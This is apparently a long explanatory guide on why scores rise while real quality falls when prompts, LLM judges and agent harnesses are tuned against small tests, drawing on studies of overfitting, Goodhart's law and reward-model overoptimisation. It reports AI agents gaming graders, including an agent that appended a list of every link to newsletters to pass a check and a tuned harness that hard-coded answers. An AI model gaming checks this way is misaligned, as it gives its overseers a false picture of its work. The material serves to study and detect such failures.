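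Real prompts also differ in quality, so the winner is likely to be better than average. Suppose the prompts' true rates are spread around 70% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and luck, again independent, adds a standard deviation of 4.6 points. The best of 50 would then score about 82%. Real quality accounts for 3² / (3² + 4.6²), or 30%, of that 12-point lead over the average prompt. The shop is right to pick the winner, but its expected true rate is about 74%, not 82%.

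*How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) found a similarly small real advantage. An optimiser chose between prompts using their scores on small samples, and the paper compared those scores with the same prompts' scores on cases outside the search. The median correlation across 34 combinations of subject and benchmark was only 0.20. On the unseen cases, the chosen prompt beat the average candidate by a median of 1.7 points. Each check on unseen cases used only 40 of them, and noise in those scores would have weakened the correlation. Even so, most of a prompt's lead on a small sample seems to have been luck.

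### When each edit depends on earlier scores

The shop could have written all 50 of those prompts before seeing a single score. In hill-climbing, each new version depends on how earlier ones did, which can inflate the score much more. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrated this with an attack on machine-learning competitions. In such a competition, entrants submit answers to questions whose correct answers are secret, and a public leaderboard shows their scores. An entrant with no skill at all can raise his score on n yes-or-no questions as follows:

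1. He writes k lists of random answers.
2. He submits each list and notes its score.
3. He throws away every list that scores below 50%.
4. For each question, he takes the answer that most of the remaining lists give, and submits the result.

Suppose there are 100 questions. A random list gets 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. He keeps the luckier half of the lists, which average about 54%, and a majority vote combines their small advantages. If he starts with 100 lists and keeps about 50, the vote is right on about 71% of the questions. With 400 lists, it is right on about 87%. On new questions he would still be guessing and would get about half of them right.

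Blum and Hardt proved that the attack can raise the score above chance by an amount of order √(k/n). If he submitted the best of his k lists instead, the gain would be of order √(log k / n), which grows far more slowly with k. The best of 400 lists would score only about 65% on the same 100 questions. Blum and Hardt also simulated the attack on 12,000 answers, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The final list scored much better than chance on those 4,000 but got only about half of the other 8,000 right.

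The refund shop's hill-climbing has a similar effect, though unintentionally, because the final prompt combines all the edits that raised the score. Even if the edits made no difference on average, each would help with some emails and hurt with others, and the shop would keep the edits that happened to suit these 100 emails.

The attack uses only scores. Someone who tunes a prompt usually also reads the failed emails and their right answers, and can write those answers into the prompt. To measure how much this can matter, Mitra and Mahmud deliberately gave the optimiser the test cases as feedback. Accuracy on those cases was 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when they withheld them.

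### Why old benchmarks held up better than feared

If researchers' ordinary work did as much damage as Blum and Hardt's attack, popular benchmarks would have become useless long ago. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked two of them, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which are collections of labelled pictures that researchers had used to test image-recognition models for almost a decade. They made new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could, then ran the old models on the new sets.

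Every model did worse on the new test. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, and the best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. The pattern doesn't fit overfitting to the old test. Researchers had more time to adapt later models to that test, so if overfitting were the cause, the later models should have gained less on the new one. Instead, each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

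Recht and colleagues considered three possible causes of such a drop. Models may have adapted to the old test, the new pictures may be of a slightly different kind, or the new sample may be unlucky. With 10,000 new pictures, bad luck could explain only about one percentage point. They concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder, and they almost exactly reproduced the old scores by using only the easiest ones.

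The refund shop could misread a drop in the same way. If its tuned prompt scores 84% on the old emails and 75% on a fresh batch, the fresh emails may simply be harder. The shop can check by running the original prompt on the fresh batch too. If the original prompt's score falls from 70% to 61%, the tuned prompt has kept its full 14-point advantage.

A second study, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019), avoided the problem of harder cases by using data from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Kaggle randomly splits each test into a public part, which produces scores during the competition, and a private part, which decides the winner. The study compared the two scores in 120 competitions and found little sign of overfitting. The scores matched closely even in the most popular of the competitions scored by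 accuracy, which received 35,247 submissions. Overfitting was somewhat more visible among the top submissions, but it was usually less than one point of accuracy.

One explanation is that the models are alike. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) examined 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the pictures, compared with the 62% expected if models of the same accuracy made their mistakes independently. As with the 50 prompts, luck that the models share can't determine which one scores highest. The paper also proves that similarity limits overfitting even when each model depends on earlier scores.

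People also use tests more cautiously than the attacker does. Blum and Hardt point out that researchers learn very little from each score if they only check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best. Their protective method, the Ladder, is based on this idea. When they examined a Kaggle competition with 1,785 valid submissions, they found little overfitting there either.

### Whether this applies to a test of 100 emails

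The reassuring results come from much larger tests, such as ImageNet's old test of 50,000 pictures. By the standard calculation that Mania and colleagues use, researchers could test 257,397 models on it and still have a 95% chance that every score was within one point of the truth, provided they chose the models in advance. On the shop's 100 emails, even a single version's score has a margin of error of 9 points.

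A simpler formula in Blum and Hardt's paper shows how much the reliability of scores depends on the number of test cases. For 50 versions chosen in advance, there is at least a 95% probability that every score on 50,000 cases is within 0.9 points of the truth. With 100 cases, that margin grows to about 20 points. These are worst-case limits, so the actual errors would usually be smaller.

Among the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, Roelofs and colleagues found five with unusually large gaps between public and private scores, and these are the competitions most like a private test. One had only 90 public cases, and two others had 100 and 209 private cases. A fourth had about 4,000 cases, but they all came from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues don't count these gaps as adaptive overfitting, partly because small tests are noisy and partly because the gaps shrank among the very best submissions.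 They tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 cases to protect against overfitting, which is more than most firms could ask an expert to label.

A small firm has some advantages in avoiding an inflated score. It may try 30 prompts rather than 30,000 models, and its prompts will have much in common. But it also reads the cases it tunes on, including the answers, which were hidden from the Kaggle competitors. Theory alone isn't enough to predict the net effect of these differences.

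Recent measurements on small sets are mixed, but in most of them some of the gain is lost on unseen cases. Mitra and Mahmud chose prompts on validation sets of 14 to 32 cases. Across 17 runs that changed the prompt, the average gain was 7.9 points on the validation cases and 5.2 on unseen ones, so about two-thirds of the gain carried over. Validation scores rose in 12 of the runs, but in 3 of those the score on unseen cases fell.

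That loss of 2.7 points is smaller than the roughly 7 points that choosing the best of three prompts on 25 cases could add if chance affected each prompt's score independently. Each run produced at most three new prompts, and the loss was probably smaller partly because they were similar. But results varied widely around the average. On the hearsay questions, one model gained 20 points in validation and only 2 on unseen cases. On a test of following instructions, the same model gained 14 points in validation and 24 on unseen cases.

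*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) also reports a smaller gain on new tasks than on the tasks used to choose the prompt. The optimiser searched for better prompts using 24 validation tasks. On 500 new tasks about different topics, the best prompt raised the average score from 0.702 to 0.781. The study attributes the difference between the two gains to choosing the prompt on a small sample with a noisy judge.

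In other cases the gain disappeared. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes attempts to improve a judge of AI-written medical notes, which raised its score by five to seven points on a set of 20 consultations but not on a separate set of 47. One apparent gain of 5.2 points came from 8 cases that improved and 3 that got worse, which gives a p-value of 0.23 by the coin-toss test. A small set can also hide a real difference. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two versions of a system each got 16 of 24 development cases right but scored more than 8 points apart on 120 new ones.

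Tuning can even make a system worse. *MAGE* (2026) reports that prompts tuned on 30 examples by an optimiser called GEPA scored 34.0%, while the original prompt scored 62.4%. The test had only 50 questions, but a gap of 28 points is hard to blame on chance. If the gain from tuning had merely failed to carry over to the test, the score would have stayed near 62%.

The best results come from studies with more cases. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) tuned prompts on 150 clinical notes and found no noticeable gap between the results on those notes and on another 150. However, it measured how much the answers agreed across different prompts, and answers can agree without being correct.

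In *VERSE*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) had an AI system repeatedly edit a coding agent's harness. The system could read attempts at 110 training tasks, and the researchers chose among the versions by their scores on 50 validation tasks. On 108 unseen tasks, the original harness scored 34.0%, and the best one chosen this way scored 42.3%. In 15 of 18 runs, the version chosen by validation score did at least as well on unseen tasks as the last version did.

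*VERSE* compares five set-ups and reports standard errors of about 1 to 3 points, calculated from three evaluations on the same 108 tasks. These errors reflect chance variation between repeated runs, but not the luck of which tasks are in the test, which adds a standard error of about 4.7 points at a score of 40%. Comparing the set-ups task by task would cancel part of that error, but the smaller differences between them remain uncertain.

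None of these studies tested a customer-service assistant that a person had edited by hand for months, so their figures are only a rough guide for the refund shop. If the shop's results resembled the average in Mitra and Mahmud's runs, a rise from 70% to 82% on the emails it tuned against would mean a true rate of about 78%. But some individual runs were much better or worse than the average.

The shop would also miss most overfitting of that size with its held-out set. If a prompt's true rate were 80%, its scores on the 60 optimisation emails and the 40 held-out emails could differ by up to 16 points through sampling error alone. The prompt full of remarks about particular kettles scored 95% on the first set and 70% on the second, a gap too large to be chance. If a prompt had overfitted by only 5 points, the shop would usually not notice.

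## Why can the score rise while the result gets worse?

Adding test cases doesn't fix a proxy failure. If the refund shop tested its assistant on a million emails, luck and overfitting would hardly matter, but the version with long replies would still score higher than the original, and customers who received them would still write again more often.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The idea is older than language models. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it for control. The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar argument about social programmes in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a version of which he presented in 1974. Campbell's law holds that the more a society bases decisions on a number, the more people will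 corrupt it, and the more its use will distort whatever it is supposed to monitor.

The best-known wording comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the growth of official audits in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

"Goodhart's law" now covers both Goodhart's idea, that a statistical relationship breaks, and Campbell's, that people cheat. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) complain in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that the term has become ambiguous. They distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

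### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Regressional Goodhart happens whenever a proxy is imperfect. Choosing the highest score selects for both real quality and the proxy's error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best one. In the refund shop, the judge might score replies slightly too high when they open by naming the product. The winning prompt out of 50 probably produces replies that are clear and also open that way. Manheim and Garrabrant think no choice of measure can avoid this effect entirely.

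In extremal Goodhart, tuning pushes the system into a range where the old relationship between score and result no longer holds. Suppose last year's staff wrote replies of 40 to 150 words, and customers had fewer questions after the longer ones. The shop concludes that fuller replies are better and says so in the rubric. That rule held for the replies the shop had seen, but after thirty edits the assistant writes 400 words, and customers stop reading before they reach the decision.

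Causal Goodhart can happen even when the score isn't pushed to an extreme. Suppose that last year customers rarely wrote again if the reply gave a date for the refund. Staff gave a date only after they had looked at the payment system and seen that the money was on its way. The shop adds "gives a date" to the rubric, an engineer adds it to the prompt, and the assistant starts promising everyone the money within five days. The judge passes these replies, but the date no longer means that anyone has checked the payment. Checking the payment was what had helped customers, so one edit is enough to stop the date from predicting whether they will write again.

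In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different goals exploits the measure. A software company that wants to sell the shop an assistant might learn that the shop compares products using its rubric. The company could then make its assistant put the headings "Decision", "Reason" and "Next step" on every reply, even when the text under them is unhelpful. An AI model can also exploit a grader without any person intending it.

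### When staff are rewarded for the score

Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "cobra effect" for one kind of adversarial failure that employers bring on themselves. The name comes from a story about colonial India, possibly untrue, in which the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras. People bred cobras to kill for the reward, and there were soon more snakes than before.

Suppose the shop offers its engineer a bonus if the score reaches 90%. She could improve the assistant, but she could also remove the most ambiguous emails from the test, persuade the head of customer support to relax the rubric, or rerun the test until she gets a lucky score. Some of these steps are hard to distinguish from honest work, because tests do contain ambiguous emails and unfair rubrics that should be fixed. But an engineer with a bonus at stake will look much harder for faults that lower her score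 than for faults that raise it.

English hospitals were given a target of seeing emergency patients within four hours. ISRF's *Target Culture and How To Defeat It* describes what the researchers Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood found about how hospitals responded. While waiting times were being measured, hospitals brought in extra emergency staff and cancelled operations elsewhere. They kept patients waiting in ambulances until managers were sure of seeing them in time, and they put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. Some patients probably got faster care while the extra staff were there, but others had their operations cancelled, which the target didn't count.

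The shop can't solve this just by rewarding a measure closer to its goal. If it paid the engineer for reducing the number of customers who write again, she could make the contact form harder to find.

### How much of a high score is real

The regressional effect is simple enough to calculate. Suppose each version's score is the sum of its true value and an error:

score = value + error

Both are measured from their averages, and they are independent and normally distributed. The expected value of a version with score s is then

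E[value | score = s] = s × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so a version that scores 3 units above average is expected to be only 1.5 units better than average.

Suppose value and error each have a standard deviation of 1. A score of 3 could come from a value of 3 and no error, or from 1.5 of each. The relative probability of a value v is exp(−(v² + (3 − v)²) / 2), which is about 0.105 for v = 1.5 and 0.011 for v = 3. The even split is more than nine times as likely because it requires two fairly unusual events rather than one very unusual event.

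The previous section applied the same formula to luck and found that only 30% of the winning prompt's lead over the average was real. A bigger test would have reduced the luck, but here the error is the judge's consistent preference for a certain style, which would remain even if the test used a million emails.

This effect is disappointing but not harmful. The version with a score of 3 has only about a 2% chance of being worse than average, and a version with a score of 4 is expected to be even better. *Embedded Agency* suggests that regressional Goodhart is the easiest kind to handle, since Bayesian statistics can correct for it. To make that correction, the shop would halve every lead before deciding what an improvement is worth. It would still pick the same version, but it might avoid paying twice as much for a model whose advantage is half what it seems.

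### Why rare, huge errors are worse

The calculation changes if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. An error more than 6 standard deviations above the average happens about once in a billion draws from a normal distribution, but about once in a thousand draws from the heavy-tailed distribution in the next table.

The table shows the expected value of a version with a given score. Value is normally distributed with a variance of 1, and so is the error in the middle column. The error in the last column also has a variance of 1 but follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom.

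| Score above average | Expected value, normal error | Expected value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

With heavy-tailed error, a version that scores 10 is expected to be worse than one that scores 2. An error of 10 is rare, but a true value of 5 is almost impossible, so nearly all versions that score 10 do so because of a huge error, and their true value is close to average.

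Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. If the error is independent of the value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the value, then as the required score rises, the expected value of the versions that reach it falls back to the average without any tuning. If the error's tail is light enough and value has no upper limit, the expected value instead grows without limit.

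For the refund shop, a heavy tail might mean that most edits change the judge's verdicts slightly, but one in a thousand produces a sentence that makes the judge pass almost anything, such as "This reply explains the decision, the reason and the next step." An engineer who tries 50 prompts will probably never find that sentence, but an automatic search through 10,000 probably will. The judge could still pass validation easily, because the 80 replies the shop used to check it are unlikely to include the sentence.

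El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Under heavy-tailed error of the kind that produces the strong form, they give a rough limit on how selective anyone should be. If ρ is the correlation between the measure and the goal, it can be counterproductive to select a smaller fraction than

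√(1/ρ² − 1)

With a correlation of 0.9, this means keeping about the top half, and with 0.99, the top 14%. Picking the best of 50 prompts, the top 2%, would require a correlation of about 0.9998, and no judge in the earlier studies came close. If the error is normal instead, a correlation of 0.99 is enough to pick roughly one version in 50 billion before the measure stops being useful.

So the shape of the tail matters a great deal, and a small test provides almost no information about it. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models, which are trained to predict which answers people prefer. The larger model's scores for 16,000 chatbot-written texts were roughly normally distributed. Its scores for random strings of text were harder to interpret, but a search for high-scoring strings found only small gains. This suggests that error is light-tailed in those two models, but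 they are small by current standards, and neither is an LLM judge with a rubric. The theorems about light-tailed error also require error to be independent of value, which Kwa and colleagues doubt is true in practice.

Limiting how high a score can go offers some protection, and Kwa and colleagues point out that it prevents the worst case. On a test of 100 emails with pass/fail grades, a trick that fools the judge on one email adds only one point. If the judge instead gave scores with no upper limit and the shop averaged them, one extremely high score could outweigh the other 99. But pass/fail grades don't protect against a trick that works on every email.

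### Where true quality peaks

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes as optimisation continues. Asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model picked the better answer in each pair it was shown, and they used these choices to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

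They optimised in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. To measure how far the answers had moved from the original model's, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

P(x) is the probability that the optimised system gives answer x, and Q(x) is the probability that the original gives it. If the optimised system always gave the same answer, and the original gave that answer one time in 1,000, the KL divergence would be log 1,000, or about 6.9. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

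Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β how quickly the benefit wears off. Both have different values for the two methods. Setting the slope to zero gives the point where true quality peaks:

best-of-n: d = α / (2β)

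reinforcement learning: d = e^(α/β − 1)

Best-of-n would lose its whole gain at twice the distance at which it peaks, and reinforcement learning at about 2.7 times that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n would peak at d = 2.5, which means picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Losing the whole gain would require picking from about 200 billion, so nobody would get that far in this example. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the original model because each step starts from the previous step's result.

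Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data for n up to 1,000, and the curve then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, led to better gold scores.

Normal regressional error alone can't make true quality fall, so Gao and colleagues think the decline is mainly extremal, meaning that the optimised answers no longer resemble the ones the proxy was trained on. The proxy score kept rising after the gold score peaked, so someone who could see only the proxy score would have had no reason to stop.

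The experiment has a serious limitation, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge. The gold model is a stand-in for people, and it may share some of the proxies' mistakes. In real tuning, there is also a gap between what people mark as better and what they want.

### Does the pattern hold for newer systems?

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), a later study of language-model training, supports part of the pattern. It examined methods that train a model on people's preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of true quality. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted these verdicts with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length, which is known to sway graders, didn't stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

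Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested how much additional preference data helps. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then measured the highest true gain that best-of-n could reach with each proxy. This peak grew only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the peak were exactly proportional to that, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, but growth faster than that clearly did not fit.

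Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the gain in a simplified model where true quality is normally distributed:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the largest KL divergence that the tuner allows, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of true quality, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Increasing K raises the limit only until K reaches log(1 + 2pM). After that, the comparisons contain no more information to guide the tuning. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting K grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Someone with few comparisons should stop tuning early, and collecting many more justifies only a little more tuning.

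The shop can't turn this formula into a number of edits. It changes a prompt by hand and doesn't know the KL divergence, and its LLM judge had already learned a lot about good customer service before seeing any of the shop's labels. These studies also show only what happens when one model's verdicts stand in for another's, because none of them measured true quality by asking people.

The evidence is less direct for LLM judges with rubrics. Ding and colleagues studied rubric edits that passed validation but skewed verdicts elsewhere. These edits caused a proxy failure, but the experiments didn't show results improving to a peak and then getting worse.

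### A newsletter that listed every link

Arize, which sells tools for testing AI systems, describes a real case in *How We Used Evals (and an AI Agent)*. The company had built a program that uses Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet to turn Arize's recent tweets into a draft newsletter. The drafts read well but got details wrong, so Arize told a Claude Code agent to run the tests, fix the problems and repeat.

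The test used 100 real tweets in five batches of 20, and each batch produced one newsletter. There were four graders:

- An LLM judge checked that the newsletter was well written and faithful to the tweets.
- A program checked for the right headings and sections.
- Another program checked that every link in the newsletter came from the source data.
- A fourth grader, also a program, checked that the newsletter contained every link from the tweets.

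The structure check passed three of the five newsletters on the first run and all five at the end. Part of the problem was a mistake in the test, which demanded a section on upcoming events even when the prompt said to leave it out. The other three graders gave these results:

| Change | Quality judge | No invented links | Every link included |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first run) | 5/5 | 1/5 | 0/5 |
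| Full web addresses in place of shortened ones | 3/5 | 4/5 | 0/5 |
| Instruction to copy addresses exactly, and room for longer output | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| List of all tweets added at the end | Not reported | Not reported | 3/5 |
| Link grader corrected | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| List removed | Not reported | Not reported | 0/5 |
| Link grader replaced by a coverage judge | 5/5 | 5/5 | No longer used |

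The first two changes were real improvements. Claude had been copying shortened addresses from tweets, so the agent replaced them with the full addresses before Claude saw the tweets. Claude had also been retyping the 19-digit numbers in tweet addresses and getting some digits wrong.

Including every link was harder because the prompt also told Claude to group related tweets, and a paragraph that combines three tweets doesn't naturally contain three links. The agent got round this by ending every newsletter with a "Tweet Sources" section that linked to each tweet. That raised the score from 0/5 to 3/5.

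The other two failures came from errors in the grader. Twitter's data had listed "Booking.com" and "agent.py" as links because they look like web addresses, and the grader counted them as missing. The agent corrected this, and every newsletter passed every check. The rise from 0/5 to 5/5 therefore came partly from a useless change to the newsletter and partly from a legitimate repair of the test.

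Then someone at Arize read the newsletters. Each ended with a list of 20 web addresses that no reader would want. Arize told the agent to remove the list, and the score for links went back to 0/5.

Arize decided it cared whether the newsletter covered every tweet, with or without a link. The agent replaced the link grader with an LLM judge that compares each tweet with the newsletter and explains its verdict. The judge's rules allow the newsletter to combine several tweets in a summary and to skip trivial ones, such as bare retweets. A newsletter passes if it covers at least 80% of the tweets. The five newsletters scored 100%, 95%, 95%, 84% and 100%. The one at 84% had left out three bare retweets, which Arize considers good editing. The rules allow this too, so the judge shouldn't have marked them as missing.

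### What the numbers could have revealed

The problem wasn't visible in the final scores. Testing on new tweets wouldn't have exposed it either, because the agent's program would have added the same section to every new newsletter. The quality judge passed all five newsletters, even though it was supposed to check that the writing was more than a list of quotations. It may have judged the articles and ignored the addresses underneath.

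The sudden rise from 0/5 to 3/5 was slightly suspicious but far from proof, because the check for invented links had risen just as fast, from 1/5 to 4/5, after a change that actually fixed the problem.

The best clue came earlier, when one link check stayed at 0/5 for three runs while the other rose to 5/5. Anthropic warns that a score stuck at zero often means the test is broken. Anyone who looked into the 0/5 would have found that the grader and the prompt had incompatible requirements. Arize could then have decided which it preferred before the agent found a way to satisfy both.

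Tracking a number that nobody was trying to improve would also have helped. If Arize had recorded how long each newsletter was, or how many of its links were in the last section, the agent's change would have been obvious. These counts have no right value, so they wouldn't make good targets, but a large jump in one of them is a reason to check what changed. The refund shop could record the average length of its replies for the same reason.

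Small differences in Arize's scores mean little, though. The quality judge's result varied between 3/5 and 5/5 on identical code, so a rise or fall of two newsletters could have been chance. Arize also reports no score from the new coverage judge for the first set of newsletters. Those newsletters may have covered the tweets as well as the later ones did, and the apparent problem with their coverage may have come only from how Arize measured it.

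## What changes when an AI agent does the tuning?

An engineer at the refund shop might try fifty edits to the prompt in a month. An AI agent can try that many overnight and read every trace. It finds both real improvements and weaknesses in the test faster than she would. But it has less information about what the shop wants, because it works only from the score, the traces and its instructions. This is why Arize's agent added a list of 20 web addresses to every newsletter.

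An agent or other program can tune the shop's assistant by rewriting the prompt, rewriting the whole harness or retraining the model. Each method lets the tuner change more than the one before.

### Searching for a better prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, present a program that improves prompts by having a language model read what went wrong. It changes only the wording of the prompts. Suppose the shop lets GEPA read 30 of its 60 optimisation emails and reserves the other 30 for comparing prompts. GEPA then works like this:

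1. It picks a prompt from its pool, which at first contains only the original.
2. It runs the assistant on three random emails from the first 30 and collects the traces, the scores and any written comments from the graders, such as "refused, policy says pay".
3. A language model reads all this and writes a new prompt.
4. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same three emails and discards it if the score hasn't risen.
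5. If the score has risen, GEPA adds the prompt to the pool and scores it on all 30 comparison emails.
6. When GEPA has used up its budget of runs, it returns the prompt with the best average on the comparison emails.

In step 1, GEPA finds the prompts that do best on at least one comparison email, drops any that another prompt beats overall, and chooses at random among the rest, favouring those that lead on more emails. A mediocre prompt therefore stays a candidate if it is the only one that gets opened boxes right. In a test on four tasks, this rule produced an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always building on the prompt with the highest average.

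Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six tasks, including mathematics and answering questions from several documents. On cases not used in the tuning, GEPA raised the average score of Qwen3 8B, a small model, from 45.2 to 54.9, and that of GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0 to 65.2. It used between 1,839 and 7,051 runs per task, where a run is one attempt at one case, and it used most of them to compare prompts. For one task it had 300 comparison cases and used 6,871 runs, so it can't have scored more than 22 prompts on all 300 cases.

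In step 3, the language model is told to find "niche and domain specific factual information" and put it in the prompt. For the shop, that could be an unwritten rule about opened boxes, which would help with new emails, but it could also be an unhelpful remark about the blue kettle. Tuned prompts can also make performance worse. A variant of GEPA that merges prompts lowered Qwen3 8B's instruction-following score from 36.9 to 28.2 on a test with kinds of instruction that the tuning cases didn't include. *MAGE* found a larger drop after tuning on 30 examples.

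GEPA, a prompt optimizer, optimizes for whatever score it is given. When Agrawal and colleagues rewarded it for lowering accuracy, it added trivia about honey and the Nile to a prompt for a mathematics exam. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, although the prompt still described the task correctly.

### Letting an agent rewrite the harness

*A practical guide to hill climbing* (Khan, 2026) describes how three people at Cline, which makes a coding agent, tuned the agent's harness by hand over a weekend. They ran the agent on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, sorted the failures by cause and fixed what they could. The score on the same 89 tasks rose from 47% to 57%. Some fixes, such as making sure the agent notices when a command has failed, should help any user. Another raised the time limit from 10 to 40 minutes per task, which helps only users willing to wait. The team set no tasks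 aside for testing, and six runs of one unchanged set-up had scored anywhere from 43% to 49%, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain would carry over to other tasks.

In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code do the tuning. The agent can change how the harness builds prompts, what it stores and looks up, and the order of its steps. It can read the code, scores and traces of every earlier version, and in the most demanding experiment it read a median of 82 files before each proposal. A typical search tried about 60 harnesses. For mathematics, the agent tried 109, using a search set of 250 problems, which is about 27,000 runs if each harness attempted every problem once.

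The traces were much more useful than the scores. In a text-classification experiment, the best harness reached 41.3% accuracy on the search set when the agent saw only code and scores, 38.7% when it also saw summaries written by a language model, and 56.7% when it saw the traces instead of the summaries. But the traces also show the agent exactly what the test cases contain, which helps it write shortcuts as well as diagnose failures.

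On Terminal-Bench 2, Lee and colleagues tuned and scored their harness on the same 89 tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, it scored 76.4%, one or two tasks better than the 74.7% of the hand-built harness that the search had started from. They call this a "discovery problem" and argue that the benchmark is too small to split. Tuning on the final cases is fine if those cases are the whole job. Agrawal and colleagues, for example, also used GEPA to speed up a fixed list of 35 programs. But the refund shop needs an assistant that can answer new emails, not only last year's.

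Lee and colleagues expected little hard-coding, because coding models tend to write coherent programs. They also searched the Terminal-Bench harnesses for text copied from particular tasks. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the same method on other tasks and found a lot of hard-coding. One benchmark was ALFWorld, in which a model does household chores in a simulated home. Starting from a 66-line harness, the agent produced a 503-line one that contained a table of where 47 kinds of object are usually found. This harness got a perfect score on the search set without calling the language model.

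Ding and colleagues split each gain into three parts:

gain = overfitting + extra computing + remainder

To measure overfitting, the researchers disable the shortcuts they can find in the tuned harness and see how far its score falls. To measure the effect of extra computing, they give the original harness as much computing as the tuned one uses. For example, if the tuned harness asks the model five times and takes the majority answer, they let the original do the same. The gain that remains is the most that a better design could account for, since they may have missed some shortcuts.

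Ding and colleagues examined 25 combinations of model, benchmark and tuning method, 21 of which had statistically significant gains on the search set. On average, overfitting explained 54% of the gain in those 21, and extra computing explained 14%. The results depended heavily on the benchmark. Nearly all of the gains on ALFWorld came from overfitting, while most of those on SWE-bench came from neither overfitting nor extra computing. But a large unexplained share did not guarantee improvement. In five of the 21 cases, the tuned harness did worse than the original on held-out tasks, and in two of those five they had found no overfitting or effect of extra computing.

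Ding and colleagues use "overfitting" in a broad sense. A table of where soap is usually found would probably help with new ALFWorld tasks too, because they follow the same patterns, so held-out tasks from the same benchmark may not expose this shortcut. The table resembles the refund shop's long replies more than the shop's remark about the blue kettle. Showing the agent its overall score on a validation set didn't prevent such shortcuts.

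An agent that sees a validation score after every round is also partly tuning to that score. In *VERSE*, Wang and colleagues went further and told their optimiser which validation tasks its latest edit had fixed or broken, but never showed it the tasks themselves. They kept the final test tasks out of this loop.

### LangChain's Better-Harness experiment

In *Better Harness* (April 2026), Trivedy describes a simpler version of harness tuning used at LangChain, which makes software for building agents. The team collects test cases from hand-written examples, failures in real use and outside datasets. It labels each case by the behaviour tested and splits each category into an optimisation set and a held-out set. After a first run on both sets, an agent reads the traces of failures and makes one targeted change to the harness at a time. The loop then checks whether more cases pass and reports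 any that have stopped passing to the agent. A person also reviews the changes.

The team tried this with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The team used two categories: choosing the right tool and asking good follow-up questions.

| Cases passed | Sonnet, before | Sonnet, after | GLM-5, before | GLM-5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, optimisation set (2 cases) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
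| Follow-up, optimisation set (3 cases) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Tools, held-out set (8 cases) | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Follow-up, held-out set (6 cases) | 2 | 6 | 1 | 6 |

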